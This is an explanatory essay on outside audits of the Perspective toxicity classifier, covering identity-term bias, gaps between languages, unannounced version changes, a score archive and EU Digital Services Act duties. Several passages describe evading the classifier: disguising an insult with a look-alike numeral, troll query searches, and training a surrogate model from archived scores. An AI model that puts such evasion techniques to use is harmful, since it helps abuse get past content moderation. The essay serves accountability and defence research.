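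The Jigsaw team repaired the training data by adding harmless text. For each overused identity term, they added passages from Wikipedia articles until the share of toxic examples among texts containing that term matched the share in the whole collection. They did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short. The repair took only 4,620 passages. To check whether any improvement came just from having more data, they also trained a control model with 4,620 random passages added.

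They tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything", with 50 or so identity terms slotted in. One of their measures adds up how far the false positive rate for each term, FPR_t, is from the overall rate, FPR:

Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

If the classifier wrongly flags 10 per cent of all harmless sentences but 60 per cent of those with "gay", that gap adds 0.5 to the sum. The repair lowered the sum by 29 per cent, while the random passages raised it by 5 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed (an AUC-ROC of 95.9 instead of 96.0), and the share of abuse the classifier missed didn't become more uneven across terms.

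Those were research models. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, tested the repair on Perspective itself by comparing its first toxicity model with its sixth. They calculated how often an abusive sentence about other groups scored higher than a harmless sentence about a given group. For "homosexual", this happened 43 per cent of the time with the first model, which is worse than chance, and 91 per cent with the sixth. The figure rose from 57 to 84 per cent for "gay" and from 67 to 98 per cent for "lesbian".

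The model's results improved less on real comments than on synthetic ones. Borkan and colleagues used 1.8 million comments from news sites and similar forums, and had raters label the identities mentioned in about 450,000 of them. The sixth model did better than the first for most groups in comments under 100 characters, where the bias had been worst. The exceptions included comments about black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless examples. Results changed little across comments of all lengths. In its slides, Conversation AI reported genuine improvement on synthetic data and "mixed results" on real data.

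The complaints led to a partial repair and also led Jigsaw to publish the 1.8 million rated comments and run a competition on them, which more than 3,000 teams entered. Researchers needed that data to work on the bias, but it is also ideal for training a surrogate model.

### Audits in other languages

In 2020 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch tested 198 phrases in English, French and German for *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”*. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32 per cent in English, compared with 3 per cent for the same sentence about a French man. A two-sentence remark ending "This is my story, as a gay man" scored 30 per cent in English, 5 per cent in French and 71 per cent in German, so a threshold of 70 per cent would flag only the German version.

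The same article also shows readers how to disguise an insult. Replacing the "d" in "stupid" with a look-alike Roman numeral lowered one insult's score from 93 to 24 per cent. AlgorithmWatch found both the bias and the disguise with the same kind of query.

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) showed that the problem with German went well beyond identity terms. The researchers scored about 2.7 million random tweets from 11 European countries. The median score was 0.075 in the German-speaking countries and 0.023 elsewhere. To check whether German speakers were simply ruder on Twitter, they machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about Covid vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German versions scored higher, with a median difference of 0.085. For Italian tweets and their English translations, the difference was close to zero.

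Machine translation can soften an insult, but the researchers got similar results when they translated Italian tweets into German. Summaries of Wikipedia articles, which are rarely rude in any language, also scored higher in German. At a threshold of 0.7, a site would have removed about ten times as many of the vaccine tweets in German as in English translation. The study shows that Perspective treated the languages differently, but no human judges read the tweets, so it is unclear how many of the German removals would have been mistakes.

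The German scores also repeated too often. The ten most common values made up over 10 per cent of the scores from the German-speaking countries, though scores to eight decimal places should hardly ever repeat. Nogara and colleagues suspected that letters like "ä" and "ö" were the cause, but German tweets without them showed the same pattern, and tweets in Swedish, which also uses them, didn't. They then trained two classifiers to predict from a tweet's words whether it would get one of the repeated scores, and neither did better than chance. They had no way of finding out what was wrong inside the model.

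Perspective missed too much toxic content in Portuguese. In *Toxic Content Detection in Online Social Networks*, Lima, Pagano and da Silva (2024) had students label 2,500 comments from Brazilian Reddit forums and compared Perspective's results with the labels from the group of students who agreed with each other most.

| Threshold | Share of flagged comments that were toxic | Share of toxic comments flagged |
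|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 15% |

The perfect figure at 0.9 is based on only 13 flagged comments, and even this group of students agreed only moderately. Still, a Brazilian site with a threshold of 0.7 would have missed more than half of the abuse, while a German one seems to have had the opposite problem. The same score meant different things in different languages, which the advice to use 0.7 or 0.9 didn't take into account.

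Buzelin, Aquino and colleagues (2024), in *A Change in Perspective*, report that Perspective scored an AUC-ROC of 74.3 on Portuguese tweets and 94.2 on English ones. The tweets came from different collections, so part of the gap may come from the tweets rather than the language. A Portuguese version of BERT beat Perspective after training on only 100 labelled messages from the same collection, while an English version never caught up, even with thousands. A newspaper in Lisbon or São Paulo could apparently have done better with an afternoon's labelling, but only if it knew that Perspective was weak in Portuguese. Jigsaw's published research gave one combined figure for a group of languages.

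### Changes that nobody announced

Outsiders could also use the scores to detect changes in the classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues noticed the drop in English scores described earlier by resubmitting old text. (They reported that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49 per cent, though their own counts give 46.) With access only to labels, they would have seen changes only in texts whose scores crossed a threshold, and might have missed smaller shifts.

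The drop mattered to researchers because many used Perspective to measure the toxicity of language models. One benchmark, HELM, gave 37 models the start of a text, let them continue it and counted how many continuations Perspective scored as toxic. HELM scored each model when it joined the benchmark and didn't update the scores later. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the same continuations in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The results changed for 13 models, and 24 moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd because its share of toxic continuations fell from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent.

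Comparisons between research papers can go wrong in the same way. One team developed UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic. The team scored its own results with a recent version of Perspective but took the scores for rival methods from an earlier paper. Newer versions tended to give lower scores, so the comparison favored UDDIA. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything, UDDIA did worse against its rivals than the team had reported.

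They advise benchmark operators to keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A newspaper could do the same each week with a few hundred old comments and adjust its threshold when the scores move, but it could still only react to changes. Perspective once exposed numbered versions, which let Borkan and colleagues compare the first model with the sixth, but by 2026 it returned no version number.

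### Measurable but not explicable

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 83 of them, researchers tested it against other classifiers or human labels, and another 18 were critiques. The other 140 used it as a tool, with 61 evaluating language models, 50 studying online discussion and 29 filtering the text that models learn from. Any error in the scores carried over into the findings of those 140 papers. If a developer used Perspective both to filter a model's training text and to grade the model afterwards, the developer could not tell from the grade what the filter had wrongly removed.

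The survey's most serious finding about outside auditing is that the disparities in Perspective's scores were "measurable but not explicable". For example, several studies found that Perspective flagged African-American English too often. The cause could be who the raters were, what Jigsaw told them to do or which comments they saw. Each cause would need a different fix, and outsiders cannot tell them apart however many queries they run. Nogara and colleagues could not explain Perspective's German scores even though they had millions of scores to work with. Dixon and colleagues could explain the scores for "gay" because they worked at Jigsaw and could count how often the word appeared in the training data.

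This limits what public scores can do for accountability, but I don't think it is a reason to withdraw them, because without them nobody outside would have known there was anything to explain.

### An archive of the scores

Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues preserved part of Perspective's record by collecting its scores for 5,897,618 texts from 77 datasets. They released the scores with identifiers in place of the texts, so anyone who wants the wording has to fetch it from the original dataset, and some tweets may no longer be available.

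The archive includes 89,483 template sentences like those Dixon and colleagues used, so researchers can still check how a late version of Perspective scored "I am a gay man", but not how it would have scored a name or phrase that isn't in the archive.

An attacker could also use the archive to train a surrogate model. About a third of the scores are for public comments that Jigsaw released for research on bias, which are easy to download. That third has about 12 times as many comments as Gil and colleagues used for their surrogate. Because the labels are Perspective's own scores, a model trained on them would also learn Perspective's quirks. An attacker querying Perspective once a second would need 68 days to collect the whole archive.

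The danger is still small. Most of the texts are ordinary comments, so a copy of the classifier would be least reliable on the odd spellings that trolls use. A troll with access can query Perspective directly until it shuts down at the end of December, and after that no site will be using it. A copy would therefore be useful mainly against a site that had trained its own replacement on the same scores.

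### Who should see the scores

West needed only a public page, Nogara and colleagues had to send millions of queries, and Dixon and colleagues had to see the training data. The table compares five ways of giving people access.

| Who has access | What they can check | What an attacker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, on a public page | Any sentence they think of, in small numbers | Which wordings score low, without posting anything |
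| Registered users | Large samples and changes over time | The same, but the operator can close the account |
| Vetted researchers | Large samples and perhaps a site's past decisions | What the researchers publish or leak |
| Independent auditors | Training data, raters' instructions, thresholds and earlier versions | What the audit report discloses |
| Anyone, by download | A fixed version of the model, as often as they like | The model's inner workings, with no limit on tests |

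Public access is most valuable for finding errors that nobody has thought to look for. The best argument for a public page is that a librarian found bias by typing in descriptions of people, after Jigsaw's staff had looked for it and missed it. A programme for vetted researchers would probably not have admitted her. Once people knew about the problem, though, testing with 77,000 template sentences measured it far better than anyone could by hand.

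Refusing to score abusive sentences would still allow most bias tests, which mainly need scores for harmless ones, but it would not stop trolls from testing well-disguised insults. The operator would need a classifier to decide which sentences to refuse, and any insult that got past it would receive a score, showing the troll that the disguise had worked.

Delaying the scores is more promising. AlgorithmWatch could have waited a day for the scores of its 198 phrases, but a troll who revises one wording at a time would get only one score a day. The 58-query search described earlier would take three days, because the troll could submit each round's candidates together. Delays would also deprive polite writers of the immediate feedback that Jigsaw built the tool to give.

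Auditors with inside access could explain a bias as well as measure it, and could check whether anyone actually lost a comment because of a high score. But they depend on the operator's cooperation, and Google didn't answer AlgorithmWatch's detailed questions. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want auditors who are independent of the classifier's makers, and a public record of what the makers changed after each finding.

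A downloadable model solves the problem of unannounced changes, because a researcher can keep the same copy for years. It also gives attackers the most help. Gil and colleagues had to build a surrogate model before they could calculate which characters to change, a step they could have skipped with a download. Researchers also can't use a download to explain a bias unless the training data and the raters' instructions come with it.

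### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. It regulates the services that carry people's posts, so its duties fall on a site that uses a classifier rather than on the classifier's supplier. None of its three most relevant articles requires anyone to publish toxicity scores.

Article 15 requires services to report on their moderation at least once a year, though most small firms are exempt. Services that use automated tools must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to break these indicators down by official EU language. This breakdown could reveal a gap like the one between German and English.

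An average error rate can hide a serious bias. In the Wikipedia data, only 0.5 per cent of comments contained the word "gay", and more than half of those were probably toxic. If a classifier wrongly flagged half of the harmless ones, its overall false positive rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. The error rate also depends on what a platform counts as an error. A platform that counts only the removals it reverses on appeal leaves out the abuse it missed and the wrongful removals that writers didn't appeal.

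Article 17 entitles people to a statement of reasons when a service removes or restricts their posts. In the statement, the service must identify the law or rule the post broke and say whether it used automated means to find the post or decide on it. The service need not include a score or threshold. This is close to the arrangement suggested earlier for explaining decisions without revealing scores.

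Newspapers may have fewer duties than social networks. Under the Act's recitals, a comment section can be a minor feature of a news site, in which case the site doesn't count as an online platform. Articles 15 and 17 may still apply, because they cover other services that host people's posts.

Article 40 applies only to the very large platforms. Regulators can order these platforms to explain how their algorithms work and how they tested them. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study risks to society, and detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. A researcher could plausibly ask for the scores behind a platform's past decisions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, show that they can keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request if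 the data would create significant security weaknesses or reveal trade secrets. Article 40 lets some outsiders check a classifier without opening it to everyone.

### What is open in December 2026

Perspective will work until the end of the month, but Jigsaw stopped handling access requests in February and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

OpenAI's moderation service is probably the closest replacement. It is free and returns a score for each category in a fixed list (Hartmann and colleagues count thirteen). Users need an account, so it belongs in the second row of the table. A newspaper that relies on it is in much the same position as one that relied on Perspective, because commenters can also open accounts and test their wording on the same model. OpenAI can also replace the model behind the "latest" setting, which would bring back the problem that Pozzobon and colleagues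 found.

Detoxify is free to download but covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. Because it was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues quote its documentation, which warns that it may score swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, are also free to download, and both judge text against a written policy. Outsiders can run the same model as a site, but their results may differ from the site's unless they also have its policy. Not having the policy makes attacks a little harder and audits much harder. A site could publish the exact policy text it gives the model. Outsiders could then reproduce its decisions, but trolls could also use the text to practise evading them.

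Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a citable version and a clear statement of what it measures and where that measurement stops applying. They also caution that the long list of Perspective's faults doesn't prove it was worse than its rivals. Jigsaw published its methods, data and some of its own failures, and nobody has comparable evidence about the closed systems.
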